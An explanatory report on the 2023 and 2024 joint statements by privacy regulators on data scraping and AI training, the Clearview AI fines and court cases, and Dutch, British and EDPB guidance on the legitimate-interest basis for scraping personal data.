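# The influence of privacy regulators' joint data scraping statements on AI training, and what critics say

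## What the two joint statements ask for and how companies answered

Data scraping is the automated extraction of data from websites. A program visits one page after another and copies their contents into a database. Search engines have worked this way since the 1990s, and many journalists and researchers depend on the same technique. Much of the data scrapers collect concerns identifiable people, since the web is full of profiles, photographs, comment threads and staff biographies. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, need enormous quantities of text, and most of them scrape it or buy it from companies that do.

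Privacy regulators, such as the United Kingdom's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), are public authorities that enforce privacy or data protection laws. In August 2023, twelve of them published a joint statement on the scraping of personal data. In October 2024, sixteen published a second statement, which also covered AI training. Neither statement has legal force of its own, so their influence depends on how companies responded.

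Most countries' privacy laws cover personal data even when it is publicly accessible. In *The Great Scrape* (2025), American law professors Solove and Hartzog justify this by arguing that people who post something count on how hard it is for strangers to find it, keep it and combine it with other facts, and that scraping takes that protection away. They cite a US Supreme Court case about FBI compilations of criminal histories, in which the Court saw "a vast difference" between records scattered across courthouses and a single computerised summary. Scholars increasingly share this view, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), a study of a web-scraped dataset for machine learning.

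The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no general exemption for public data, so anyone who uses personal data under it needs one of six lawful bases. Consent is one, but no scraper can realistically ask millions of strangers for it. In practice, that leaves legitimate interest, which requires the company to weigh its own interest against the rights of the people concerned. Solove and Hartzog doubt that scraping for AI reliably passes this test, because a general-purpose model has no specific purpose to weigh. Many US state privacy laws, by contrast, exempt publicly available information.

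### The 2023 statement

Both statements came from the International Enforcement Cooperation Working Group of the Global Privacy Assembly, a worldwide association of privacy regulators. The similarly named Global Privacy Enforcement Network (GPEN) is a different body. The Global Privacy Assembly's *International Enforcement Cooperation Working Group Report* (2025) lists GPEN among the outside networks the group wants to cooperate with.

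The idea for the first joint statement dates from 2021. According to the Global Privacy Assembly's *International Enforcement Working Group Report* (2023), Hong Kong's regulator chaired a session that May on a scraping incident at Facebook. The next month, Australia's regulator led a confidential discussion of scraping more broadly, in which members compared their laws and closed cases. Australia then set up a subgroup, and in July 2023 the Australian and Canadian offices circulated a final draft. Work was well under way before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which helps explain why the drafters treated scraping as a leak from social networks and never mentioned artificial intelligence.

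Privacy regulators from twelve jurisdictions signed the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (2023): Argentina, Australia, Canada, Colombia, Hong Kong, Jersey, Mexico, Morocco, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. They sent it directly to Alphabet (for YouTube), ByteDance (TikTok), Meta (Facebook, Instagram and Threads), Microsoft (LinkedIn), Sina (Weibo) and X. The regulators addressed all six as companies whose sites display the personal data that others scrape, not as AI developers, though several also developed AI.

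Their central demand was that hosts protect people's data from unlawful scraping with several layers of defence, in proportion to how sensitive the data is. They suggested that a host:

- make a particular team or role responsible for scraping;
- cap the number of profiles that one account can visit per hour or day ("rate limiting"), and watch for new accounts that look people up unusually fast;
- search for bots, for instance by spotting one set of login details in use at many locations within a short time, set CAPTCHAs (puzzles that separate people from programs) and block suspicious internet addresses;
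- send scrapers cease-and-desist letters, demand that they delete the data and prove it, and go to court to enforce its terms;
- notify regulators and the people affected wherever the law counts the scraping as a data breach.

Hosts should also stress-test these controls and keep figures on scraping incidents. The item on breaches carries the most legal risk, since a host that reports mass scraping as a breach admits that its own security may have failed. Stephen Bonner, then deputy commissioner at the ICO, repeated the point in the ICO's *Joint statement on data scraping and data protection* (2023).

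The signatories worded almost all their other expectations as things companies "should" do. They explained that many of these recommendations were "explicit statutory requirements in particular jurisdictions", or might become so once courts and regulators interpreted the law. They did not say which ones, or where, so a company's lawyers had to work that out country by country. The request for answers was milder still, and a company broke no rule by ignoring the letter. The regulators said they would "welcome any feedback" within one month, would share it among themselves and might publish it.

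### What the 2024 statement added

Guernsey and Spain endorsed the first statement after its publication, and the addition of Israel and Monaco brought the number of signatories to sixteen for the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Concluding joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (2024). The law firm Hogan Lovells observed in *Global privacy regulators update guidance on protecting against unauthorized data scraping* that many of the concluding statement's recommendations repeat earlier ones. The signatories specified that small companies have the same duty as large ones, and suggested cheaper tools for them. They also added two points of greater substance.

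Several companies told the regulators that they sometimes permit scraping or other bulk collection for commercial reasons. They authorise it through their terms and conditions, which generally require the other party to follow the law, but they find it hard to tell afterwards what that party does with the data. The regulators answered that a contract cannot by itself make scraping lawful. The company still needs a lawful basis for sharing the data, must be open about what it allows and must get consent where the law requires it. They also said that a clause that only requires the other party to obey the law is not enough. They wanted terms that could limit which data the other party takes and for what purpose, and they wanted companies to monitor and enforce those terms.

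The other addition concerns companies that train AI models on scraped datasets or on posts from their own platforms. They must comply with privacy law and any AI-specific law, and the signatories expect them to follow regulators' guidance where it exists. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's press release, *Global privacy authorities issue follow-up joint statement on data scraping* (2024), lists this first among the new expectations. The statement itself covers AI development in two of its 35 numbered paragraphs and a one-sentence reminder in the conclusion.

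### The companies' replies

Five of the six companies entered into a dialogue, according to Canada's application for a Global Privacy Assembly award, the *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2024 Entry Form* (2024). In it, the Canadian office described the exercise as "soft enforcement" and did not name the company that did not take part. An award application is not a neutral source, but the ICO had already given the same number to a trade publication, Cybersecurity Law Report, which reported it in *Scraping Battles*.

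The exchange took place in writing and by video over several months. Afterwards, the signatories wrote that the companies had "generally confirmed" having many of the suggested measures, including dedicated teams, rate limits, bot detection and legal letters. The companies also described defences not on the regulators' list, such as random account addresses and page elements that confuse automated tools. They reported that scrapers now use AI to imitate human visitors, and that they themselves use AI to detect scrapers.

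This is weak evidence that the statement changed anything. The regulators had acknowledged in 2023 that some networks already had controls against scraping and that their own expectations built on that work, so the companies were in part confirming a list drawn from their own practice. Solove and Hartzog quote Meta's public account of its defences, which is close to the regulators' list: a team of more than 100 people, limits on how much data one person can obtain, and hundreds of enforcement actions, including lawsuits and cease-and-desist letters. Meta also had a better reason to act than the statement, because Ireland's regulator had fined it €265 million in November 2022, partly for failing to prevent scraping, according to lawyers writing on Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor blog. The 2024 text doesn't date any of the measures, so it is unclear which ones companies built in response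 and which they already had.

Outsiders also cannot check the companies' replies. The Cybersecurity Law Report understood that the regulators would summarise the comments publicly in April 2024, but the written summary came in October and attributes nothing to any named company. No signatory appears to have published a reply in full. The signatories said they had asked the companies about their own scraping and about training language models on scraped data, but they reported none of the answers.

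Nobody seems to have measured scraping before and after the joint statements. Canada had good reason to include such a figure in its award entry but didn't. The regulators had told hosts in 2023 to collect metrics on scraping incidents, so any company that followed the advice could have supplied some.

The evidence linking the joint statement to changes in AI training is weaker in Britain. In October 2023 a member of the public asked how and when the regulator was enforcing the law against scraping for commercial language models, and the ICO (2023) replied that the joint statement set out its position. The only enforcement step it mentioned was a preliminary notice to Snap about risk assessment for a chatbot. The following June an ICO official, Steele (2024), in *ICO/LinkedIn follow up*, requested LinkedIn's impact assessments for its generative AI features and included the joint statement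 in a set of useful links. By 20 September LinkedIn had suspended AI training on British users' data, after the ICO raised concerns, according to the regulator's *Our statement on changes to LinkedIn AI data policy* (2024). The joint statement, which Steele linked only as background reading, may have played a part, but the ICO's request for documents under its own statute is the more likely cause of the suspension.

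The ICO's response to a later request for its correspondence with AI developers shows why the public record is so limited. The ICO (2024) withheld the content of its discussions with X and LinkedIn about AI training, arguing that companies would be less candid if they feared disclosure. The argument is reasonable, and it would apply equally to the talks on the joint statement. It also implies that such talks work best when they are confidential, which prevents outsiders from verifying that they work.

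### Objections to the statements

Critics from opposite camps agree that the regulators focused on the wrong party. Solove and Hartzog found it striking that the 2023 signatories did not focus on the scrapers' own violations, or explain how they would enforce the law against scrapers and hosts. At a conference panel with four of the regulators, David Patariu, representing an industry association called the Mitigating Unauthorized Scraping Alliance (MUSA), called social networks victims and wanted regulators to turn their attention to the scrapers and the marketplaces for scraped data (Venable, *MUSA+IEWG Panel at the IAPP Global Privacy Summit 2024 (GPS24)*, 2024).

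The two camps disagree about hosts' duties. Solove and Hartzog think that protection against scraping is part of ordinary data security, and they compare an undefended site to a house with the back door open. MUSA holds that scraping is an abuse and should not count as a breach, which would free hosts from the duty to report it. One Canadian official said after the panel that she had not realised how hard it is to tell a scraper from a user, and the 2024 statement acknowledges this difficulty. But the regulators kept the sentence on reportable breaches. They also wrote that neither statement was "primarily directed at data scrapers", while reminding commercial scrapers that privacy law applies to them. Starting with hosts is practical because they are few and easy to find, but it does nothing about the data that AI developers have already collected.

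The regulators' confidence in the hosts also rests on their claim that social networks are motivated to prevent "unauthorized" scraping. No doubt they are, but unauthorised scraping means scraping without the host's permission, which is different from scraping that breaks privacy law, and a host can profit from scraping that it authorises. Solove and Hartzog argue that companies often invoke privacy as a pretext for protecting an asset, and mention that Meta once hired a firm to scrape for it and later sued the same firm for scraping Meta. On this view, the passage on contracts is the most demanding part of either statement, because there the regulators asked hosts to act against their commercial interest.

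The most obvious objection to what the signatories said about AI is that they restated existing law. A developer who is told that training must comply with privacy law still doesn't know whether legitimate interest covers a dataset of billions of pages. The law firm William Fry, in *(Un)Lawful Data Scraping + Personal Data = Data Protection*, called the text non-binding but a helpful guide, which seems about right. Bonner defended the first statement by saying it gave "certainty, and consistency across borders". A joint rejection by sixteen authorities of the claim that anyone may freely take public data does have some value, since OpenAI and Clearview AI have both defended their scraping by saying that the data was public. The signatories referred readers elsewhere on the harder question of legitimate interest. The footnotes in the Hong Kong regulator's copy, PCPD's *Concluding joint statement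 on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (2024), cite Dutch and Italian guidance and a British consultation.

Four of the six companies are American, but neither the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) nor California's privacy agency signed. Both belong to the Global Privacy Assembly, and the FTC sat on the working group's cybersecurity subgroup at the time. Lawyers at WSGR Data Advisor attribute their absence to the First Amendment's protection of free speech, which has led US states to exempt public information from their privacy laws. Treasury & Risk's *International Regulators' Unease With AI Data Scraping Creates Gulf With US* (2023) described the result as a gulf, because a common American business practice may be a reportable breach elsewhere.

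American courts have also made one of the recommended safeguards, legal action against scrapers, less reliable. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, a federal appeals court held that scraping public profiles probably does not violate the main US anti-hacking statute. In January 2024, Meta lost a ruling to the scraping company Bright Data and then dropped the rest of its case.

The Irish and Dutch regulators did not sign either. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is Meta's lead authority, the EU regulator with primary responsibility for the company, so its signature would have counted most for Meta's European users. The Dutch authority has taken one of the strictest published positions on scraping. No EU member state's regulator signed in 2023, and only Spain's had joined by 2024. The signatories did not explain these absences. In their defence, the GDPR binds companies in Ireland and the Netherlands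 whether or not the local regulator signs a joint statement.

Another worry is that the regulators' advice could help the largest platforms. Solove and Hartzog argue that an outright ban on scraping would favour companies that already hold large amounts of data, because they could train AI on their own users' posts while smaller rivals would lack such data. It would also deprive journalists and researchers of a way to hold those companies to account. The regulators never proposed a ban, and their rule on AI training covers a platform's own data as well as scraped data, which answers part of the objection.

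The signatories acknowledged the value of socially beneficial research and recommended that hosts grant researchers access through an API, a controlled channel for requesting data. But hosts control that access, and many social networks restricted their APIs or raised the price after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018. The signatories also warned that some privacy laws contain no exception for research. European law is more permissive. *Web Scraping for Research* (2024) concludes that academics who scrape can probably avoid notifying each person individually, because the GDPR waives that duty where the effort would be disproportionate. Researchers elsewhere may have no such exemption, and a cautious host has good reason to refuse them access.

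It is unclear whether informal cooperation between regulators changes what companies do. The Global Privacy Assembly's *International Enforcement Working Group Report* (2024) describes the scraping initiative favourably and, a few pages later, gives sobering results from the Canadian office's survey of authorities about enforcement cooperation. Most replied that they were legally and practically able to cooperate, but they gave few concrete examples from specific investigations, and most had never used the working group's handbook on cooperation.

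The regulators answer that talking takes few resources, reaches several companies at once and leaves national powers intact. In 2024 they thanked the companies for making progress possible without "formal, resource-intensive enforcement action", and warned that inadequate safeguards could still lead to it. To show that they do enforce together, they cited their joint investigations of Clearview AI, which scraped faces for a recognition service. The exercise surely took few resources, but it was slow. More than two years passed between the first discussion and the first statement, and another fourteen months before the second. The WSGR Data Advisor lawyers had expected a sweep of social networks to follow the 2023 statement, but the signatories reported discussions instead.

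Law firms may have influenced companies more than the meetings did. RPC's *UK ICO publishes joint statement on data scraping* (2023) recommended the first statement to clients as "an invaluable blueprint", and other firms turned it into checklists. A company lawyer who reads that many of the items are already law somewhere has a reason to act on them even if no regulator contacts the company. However, these firms sell compliance advice, so they have an interest in telling companies to act, and none of them reported a client that changed its practices.

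### The 2026 statement on AI-generated images

The working group issued another joint statement in February 2026, this time on AI systems that produce realistic images and videos of real people without their consent. According to *AI-generated imagery and protection of privacy*, published by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), 61 authorities backed the statement. The EDPB brings together the EU's privacy regulators, and its chair, Anu Talus, signed on its behalf, so the EU's regulators were represented collectively, as they had not been in the scraping statements. The new statement addressed the companies that develop and use the AI systems, whereas the 2023 statement addressed hosts.

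The demands were as general as before. The signatories asked companies for robust safeguards, meaningful transparency, effective ways for people to protect themselves, attention to the risks for children and early engagement with regulators. The ICO said in its announcement that such joint initiatives "help provide regulatory certainty", much as Bonner had said of the first scraping statement. It added that it would act where companies had not met their obligations.

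## Clearview AI: fines and orders against a company that scrapes faces

Clearview AI, an American company, has built a searchable database of billions of faces from pictures on public web pages. The regulators who signed the 2023 joint statement warned websites that scraped data could end up in facial recognition databases of this kind. Regulators in Europe, Canada and Australia have also acted against Clearview itself, issuing fines and orders to stop collecting faces and delete those it holds. These decisions are legally binding and target the scraper, as critics of the joint statements wanted. As far as is publicly known, Clearview has paid none of the fines.

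### How the service works

The best public description of how Clearview's system works is the evidence its general counsel, Jack Mulcaire, gave to a British tribunal, set out in the Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025). Clearview's programs copy images from public web pages, and software discards those without a face. Clearview keeps the rest, along with the page address, any accompanying text and, for a social media photo, the name and description on the profile. An algorithm then converts each face into a vector, a long list of numbers that work as coordinates. Similar faces get similar coordinates, and Clearview stores their vectors close together so that searches run quickly.

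A client, typically a police force, uploads a photograph. The system turns the face in it into a vector as well, compares it with the stored ones and returns up to 120 pictures, closest match first, each with a link to the page it came from. A green or amber circle shows how alike the faces are, but the client has to decide whether they belong to the same person. In October 2022 the database held over 20 billion images and was growing by an estimated 75 million a day.

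Clearview's scrapers do not get around passwords or privacy settings. Its own general crawler also skips sites whose robots.txt file, a notice to automated visitors, excludes search engines, but its outside contractors ignore those notices. Clearview relies heavily on the fact that anyone could have looked at the pictures it collects one at a time.

### The British case

The ICO and Australia's privacy regulator opened a joint investigation of Clearview in July 2020. By then the company had ended a trial with a small number of British clients, who ran 721 searches between June 2019 and March 2020. In May 2022 the ICO fined Clearview £7,552,800, less than half the sum it had proposed six months earlier, and ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' images and delete the ones it had. The ICO found, among other breaches, that Clearview had no lawful basis for its database and had failed to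 inform the people in it.

Clearview appealed the next month. It disputed the breaches, but the litigation since then has concerned the preliminary question of whether the ICO had any power over it. The UK GDPR covers a company with no British office if it offers goods or services to people in the UK, or if its use of their data relates to monitoring their behaviour there. Clearview no longer had British clients, so the ICO relied on the monitoring condition.

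In October 2023, two months after the first joint statement, the First-tier Tribunal ruled for Clearview. It agreed with the ICO that police clients use the search results to monitor people, and that Clearview's work relates to that monitoring. But all of Clearview's clients at the time did law enforcement or national security work for foreign states. The tribunal held that such work lies outside the scope of EU law, so neither the EU GDPR nor the UK GDPR, which kept the same exclusion, applied to Clearview.

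The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. The ICO won on three of its four grounds of appeal, according to its announcement, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The fourth ground, about the British trial searches, failed because the ICO had not pressed the point at the first hearing.

The judges read the exclusion as covering only matters that EU member states have kept for themselves, such as their own national security. Foreign governments are exempt under international law instead, and the judges had seen no authority extending that immunity to a private company selling its services. Clearview's barrister, Anya Proops, had not claimed immunity for the company. She argued that when a police force uploads a photo, its work and Clearview's become "two sides of the same coin", so regulating Clearview would change a tool used by a foreign state.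 The judges saw two parties doing separate tasks one after the other, as in any exchange of electronic data.

The judges went further than the first tribunal on monitoring and held that Clearview itself monitors people. Clearview had argued that it only collects and indexes pictures, that it does not sort them by behaviour and that none of its staff can see them. The judges adopted an example from the ICO's lawyers, a camera that records a hotel lobby. The hotel is monitoring its guests even if nobody watches the recording, because it made the recording in case someone needed it. The analogy is imperfect, since a lobby camera films whatever happens in front of it, while Clearview gathers scattered pictures that other people published. The judges made a stronger point when they said that anyone who wanted to monitor people would file the records by person, as Clearview does.

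One man's file in evidence contained police mugshots and photos of him with a child, smoking, holding a lot of dollar bills and carrying a handgun. These images were searchable before any client uploaded a picture of him. As an alternative ground, the judges held that the law also covers a company whose work relates to monitoring done by someone else.

Proops also argued that Parliament's attempts to assert authority over foreigners outside the UK are usually futile and offensive to other countries. She called it wholly disproportionate to impose the GDPR on Clearview over a trivial amount of British data. The evidence gave her some support, because the first tribunal had only inferred that foreign police searches return pictures of UK residents. The judges answered that legislators had expressly extended the law abroad, and that proportionality would matter when a tribunal considers the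 penalty. They were probably right about the law, but the later history of the fines largely supports her point about futility.

The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the three grounds of appeal, based on a document filed by Privacy International, a charity that supports the ICO in the case. The charity says Clearview loses the whole appeal if the court finds that Clearview itself monitors behaviour. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview denies doing so and argues that a deletion order could end its business.

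No judgment had appeared by early December 2026. More than four years after the fine, the ICO has established at most that it had the power to impose it. If the ICO wins, the case goes back to the First-tier Tribunal, which has yet to decide whether Clearview broke the law.

The law firm Ashfords linked the case to AI training in *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026). The ruling matters less for the large chatbot developers, which already fall under the UK GDPR because they offer services to people in Britain. It matters more for a foreign company that scrapes and sells personal profiles but has no British customers. Collecting text for training may not count as monitoring, because the judges' test depends on the prospect that someone will use the data to profile individuals.

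### Fines and orders elsewhere

European privacy groups challenged Clearview in May 2021 (Euronews, *European privacy groups challenge facial scan firm Clearview*, 2021). Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million the following year. In September 2024, the Dutch authority imposed the largest fine. The EU fines total about €96 million, excluding the further penalties the Dutch authority threatened.

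| Where | What the regulator ordered | What Clearview did |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2021 | Stop collecting Australians' faces and delete those held | Appealed, then withdrew in 2023; no public proof of deletion |
| Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec, 2021 | Stop offering the service, stop collecting residents' faces and delete them | Had already left Canada; went to court in Alberta and British Columbia |
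| Italy and Greece, 2022 | €20 million each, with a ban and deletion | No known payment |
| France, 2022 and 2023 | €20 million and deletion, then €5.2 million for not showing compliance | No known payment |
| Netherlands, 2024 | €30.5 million, and up to €5.1 million more if violations continued | Called the decision unenforceable; no known payment |

In Australia, the 2021 order against Clearview remained in force after the company withdrew its appeal, but in August 2024 the privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, announced that further action was not warranted. She added that generative AI was making practices like Clearview's more common, and mentioned the 2023 joint statement, which covers the duties of websites that host personal data.

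A joint investigation by Canada's federal privacy office and three provincial ones found in February 2021 that Clearview had broken the law. The federal office could only make recommendations, so the provinces issued the orders. British Columbia's Supreme Court upheld the province's order in December 2024. By the time of the Upper Tribunal's ruling, Clearview was fighting in appeal courts in both Britain and Canada, according to Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI clarifies GDPR scope*.

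An Alberta judge gave Clearview a partial victory in May 2025, and his reasoning bears directly on AI training. Alberta's law let organisations use "publicly available" information without consent, but defined the term too narrowly to cover most of what people post online. The judge held that this unjustifiably limited freedom of expression, partly because the consent requirement would also apply to ordinary search engines, and he widened the exception. Organisations in Alberta still need a reasonable purpose to use such information, and the commissioner had found that Clearview lacked one. But the ruling weakens the signatories' position that public data keeps its protection, at least where that protection depends on consent.

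Of the authorities in these cases, only the British, Australian and federal Canadian regulators signed the scraping statements. The four EU regulators that imposed the largest fines did not.

### Whether compulsion worked

The fines have failed mainly because Clearview has no office or known assets in the countries that imposed them, and American courts generally refuse to collect penalties for foreign governments. According to a July 2026 post in Techdirt's *Clearview stories*, Clearview also has little business in Europe to lose, and its American customers include immigration enforcement.

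Regulators can claim more success in keeping Clearview out of their markets, but the company ended its British trial in March 2020 and left Canada that July, before any of the orders. Press coverage and the opening of investigations probably contributed more to these exits than the fines did. Regulators can also punish Clearview's local clients, as Sweden's did in 2021 when it fined the national police for using the service. This protects people from searches by their own police but leaves their faces in Clearview's database.

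Clearview's clearest change in practice came after it settled a case in Illinois in May 2022. According to the Upper Tribunal, it blocked searches of photos with location data from the state and stopped creating vectors from images that showed signs of coming from there. The filter must miss many Illinois photos, because Clearview estimated that only 2% of its images carried location data. But the filter weakens the company's argument to Canadian regulators that it cannot separate out the residents of one place.

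People suing Clearview in American courts have also struggled to get money from it. A nationwide class settlement offered people a stake in the company instead of cash, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US*. In July 2026 a federal appeals court threw out the settlement, describing its benefits for the nationwide class as "meager", according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*.

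Clearview is an extreme case, so it is a poor guide to how a company with European offices and customers would respond to the same orders. It does show that fines and orders have little effect when regulators can neither seize a company's assets nor close a market to it. Long appeals over jurisdiction also delay any ruling on the scraping itself, which the Upper Tribunal sent back undecided in 2025.

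Some of Clearview's opponents have therefore turned their attention to its managers. The Dutch authority said in 2024 that it was examining whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. If prosecutors take up the case, the managers could face arrest if they travel to Europe.

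## Dutch, British and EU guidance on scraping for AI training

The British courts have not yet ruled on whether Clearview's scraping was lawful, so AI developers have to look to regulators' guidance to learn when they may scrape personal data. Guidance does not bind the courts, and in 2024 the EU's highest court rejected part of what the Dutch regulator had written. But regulators also enforce the law, so companies can use their guidance to see which practices could lead to a fine.

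Dutch, British and EU regulators agree that a private company that scrapes the web can realistically rely only on legitimate interest, but they have disagreed about how hard that legal basis is to use.

### The three conditions of legitimate interest

A company can rely on legitimate interest only if it meets three conditions. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, adopted on 7 July 2026, give the fullest account of how these conditions apply to AI training.

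The company must first have a legitimate aim that is lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. The EDPB accepts, for example, developing a chatbot to assist users. General-purpose models lack a specific purpose, which troubled Solove and Hartzog. For these models, the EDPB recommends that developers describe their objective, such as whether it is commercial or scientific. Almost any developer can do that, so this condition now excludes very few.

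The scraping must also be necessary for the aim, so a developer has to show that the data would help and that no equally effective method intrudes less on people's privacy. The EDPB suggests possible alternatives to scraping a large part of the internet, such as narrower collection criteria, pseudonymised data (with names and other direct identifiers replaced) and synthetic data (generated by a computer).

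Finally, the company weighs its interest against the rights of the people whose data it collects. The result depends on how sensitive the data is, how much the company collects, what could happen to those people and whether they could reasonably expect this use. If their rights outweigh the company's interest, it can add safeguards beyond those the law requires and weigh the two again. Most of the uncertainty about AI training comes from this step, because two careful lawyers can assess the same dataset and disagree.

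### The Dutch guidance and the tennis association case

The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, took the strictest line. On 1 May 2024 it announced that scraping personal data for purposes such as AI training was "almost always a violation" of the GDPR, as Pinsent Masons' *Dutch web-scraping guidance warns businesses of GDPR breach risks* reported. The regulator's guidance, *Richtlijnen scraping door private organisaties en particulieren* (guidelines on scraping by private organisations and individuals), is more cautious. It concludes that scraping will often be unlawful and that only targeted or very targeted scraping seems capable of meeting the law. A company that follows public news sites for developments in its own field has a fair chance of complying, while one that scrapes the internet to build and sell profiles of people probably has none.

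The first of two main arguments for this conclusion was that an interest is legitimate only if some law protects it, as with fraud prevention or freedom of information. A purely commercial interest therefore failed the first condition, and the regulator said explicitly that this applied to companies training generative AI. A company that also had a legally protected interest could still meet the condition, so the British law firm Mishcon de Reya overstated the guidance when it took it to mean that commercial scrapers always need explicit consent.

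Dutch lawmakers and the European Commission criticized the position, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU Regulator Adopts Restrictive GDPR Position on Data Scraping Impacting AI Technologies* (2024). The position was also legally uncertain from the start, because an Amsterdam court had already asked the EU Court of Justice whether a purely commercial interest could count as a legitimate interest. The regulator wrote that it would keep its view until that court ruled.

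In the case, which did not involve scraping, the Dutch tennis association (KNLTB) gave its members' data to two sponsors for payment, and the sponsors sent the members advertising. One sponsor was a gambling operator, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 4 October 2024, C-621/22, Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond*. The regulator fined the association, which argued that it had a legitimate interest.

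On 4 October 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that a purely commercial interest can qualify as a legitimate interest under certain conditions (CMS, *European Court overrules Dutch Data Protection Authority*). Simmons & Simmons' *ECJ rules on commercial interests as legitimate interest* (2024) explains that the interest does not have to appear in EU or national law. The law firm HSF Kramer traces the dispute to guidance the Dutch regulator issued in 2019, so companies in the Netherlands had spent five years under a stricter rule than the GDPR's.

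The judgment did not affect the regulator's second argument, which may be harder for AI developers to answer. The GDPR generally prohibits the use of data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other subjects. The main exceptions are explicit consent and data that people have clearly made public themselves. Broad scraping collects such data even when the developer does not intend it. The Dutch regulator held that if a company stores this data in the same database as ordinary personal data, the prohibition covers the whole database. Under that interpretation, a few sentences about someone's illness could make an entire training set unlawful.

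The regulator has since softened its tone. In February 2026, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' policy paper *Verantwoord vooruit* ("responsibly forward") (2026) said that companies can lawfully develop generative AI under the GDPR, although it saw difficulties and stressed technical safeguards. New guidance followed on 14 July 2026, a week after the EDPB's draft. According to MLex's *GDPR obligations for gen-AI developers highlighted by Dutch data watchdog* (2026), the regulator wants to speed up AI innovation while holding companies to the rules. The guidance covers collecting data and training on it, and Digital Government's *Working with generative AI?* (2026), a Dutch government page, describes it as the regulator's initial interpretation. The court's ruling explains why the regulator could no longer reject commercial interests outright, but it does not fully explain the friendlier tone.

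### The British consultation

The ICO started from a more permissive position. In January 2024 it opened a series of consultations on generative AI with a paper about the lawful basis for scraping. It provisionally accepted that a developer's commercial interest could be legitimate. It also accepted that most generative AI training was possible only with the volume of data that large-scale scraping provides, which came close to conceding in advance that scraping was necessary.

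The ICO's conclusions, published in December 2024, were tougher. It still regarded legitimate interest as the only available lawful basis, but it no longer assumed that scraping was necessary. Respondents had pointed out that some publishers collect personal data directly from people and license it openly, so the ICO now expected developers to show why they couldn't use such sources. It also called scraping for AI training a high-risk activity that people cannot see, and warned that developers who tell the public too little will struggle to pass the balancing test.

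The British and Dutch regulators' positions have moved closer because the ICO became stricter about necessity and the Dutch authority lost its argument about commercial aims. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced a list of "recognised legitimate interests", such as preventing crime and responding to emergencies, for which companies can skip the balancing test, but the list does not include AI training.

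### The EDPB's draft guidelines

The EDPB's draft matters more than any single regulator's guidance because it is common guidance for all the EU's national regulators, including those that did not sign the scraping statements. Its consultation ran from 8 July to 30 October 2026, according to the EDPB's consultation page.

The draft covers private companies that scrape other people's sites, or pay someone else to scrape them, to train generative AI. It also covers developers who reuse a dataset that another company scraped. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) therefore advises organisations that buy generative AI systems, as well as those that build them, to take note.

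The draft does not cover two large groups: data brokers that scrape and sell datasets but do not train models themselves, and companies that train on personal data they already hold, such as a social network with its users' posts. The GDPR still applies to both groups, but a platform that trains on its own forum has to look elsewhere for the kind of advice that the draft's 22 pages give a small developer that scrapes one.

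The EDPB rules out consent in practice, and adds that people who publish something do not consent to scraping by doing so. A missing robots.txt file is not consent either.

The rules on informing people are more flexible. The GDPR's exception for cases where telling each person would take disproportionate effort can also cover AI developers, and the EDPB gives two examples of where the line falls:

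- A developer collects up to twenty years of posts from social media and forums, without direct identifiers. It has no practical way to contact the authors, so a public notice and other safeguards are enough.
- A developer collects two years of discussions from a closed group of 5,000 people, with their full names and email addresses. It can contact them, so it must inform each one.

A public notice has to describe the types of data, the purpose, the lawful basis and the sources, and list the scraped sites as completely as possible. The EDPB warns commercial developers not to use the exception routinely, but its first example resembles the ordinary way of building a language model, so many developers will use it routinely anyway. A notice on a developer's website is also of limited value to people who have never heard of the company.

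### When a site blocks scrapers

The EDPB tells developers to leave out websites that clearly oppose scraping, for example through robots.txt or a CAPTCHA. In 2024, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens had treated compliance with robots.txt as a voluntary extra safeguard. The EDPB lists it under data minimisation, the duty to collect no more personal data than necessary, which makes it much harder for developers to treat it as optional.

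Such barriers also affect the balancing test, because they change what people can expect. In Example 4 of the draft, a platform is open to everyone, does not prohibit scraping and tells its users that others may scrape their content. The EDPB concludes that these users can reasonably expect third parties to scrape their data for AI development. In Example 5, a platform uses robots.txt and CAPTCHAs and states that it does not allow the use of its users' data for AI. The EDPB concludes that its users cannot reasonably expect scraping for that purpose. A developer therefore has a weaker case for scraping a post from the second platform than from the first, even if the post and the harm from its misuse would be the same.

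The EDPB's approach implies, though the EDPB does not say so, that a host can limit what scrapers may lawfully do by putting up barriers. The 2023 joint statement urged social networks to use CAPTCHAs, among other safeguards, as technical obstacles, but it created no new legal problem for scrapers that got past them. Under the EDPB's approach, a CAPTCHA counts against the scraper legally even if it fails to stop the program.

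Users' expectations are only one factor in the balancing test, so whether a site blocks scrapers does not settle the test by itself. Example 5 combines technical barriers with an explicit public statement, and the EDPB ties the effect on expectations to whether users know about the barriers. Blocking bots without telling users may therefore affect their expectations less, although developers should still exclude the site under the minimisation rule. The draft does not explain what developers should do with an old dataset copied from a site before it began blocking scrapers.

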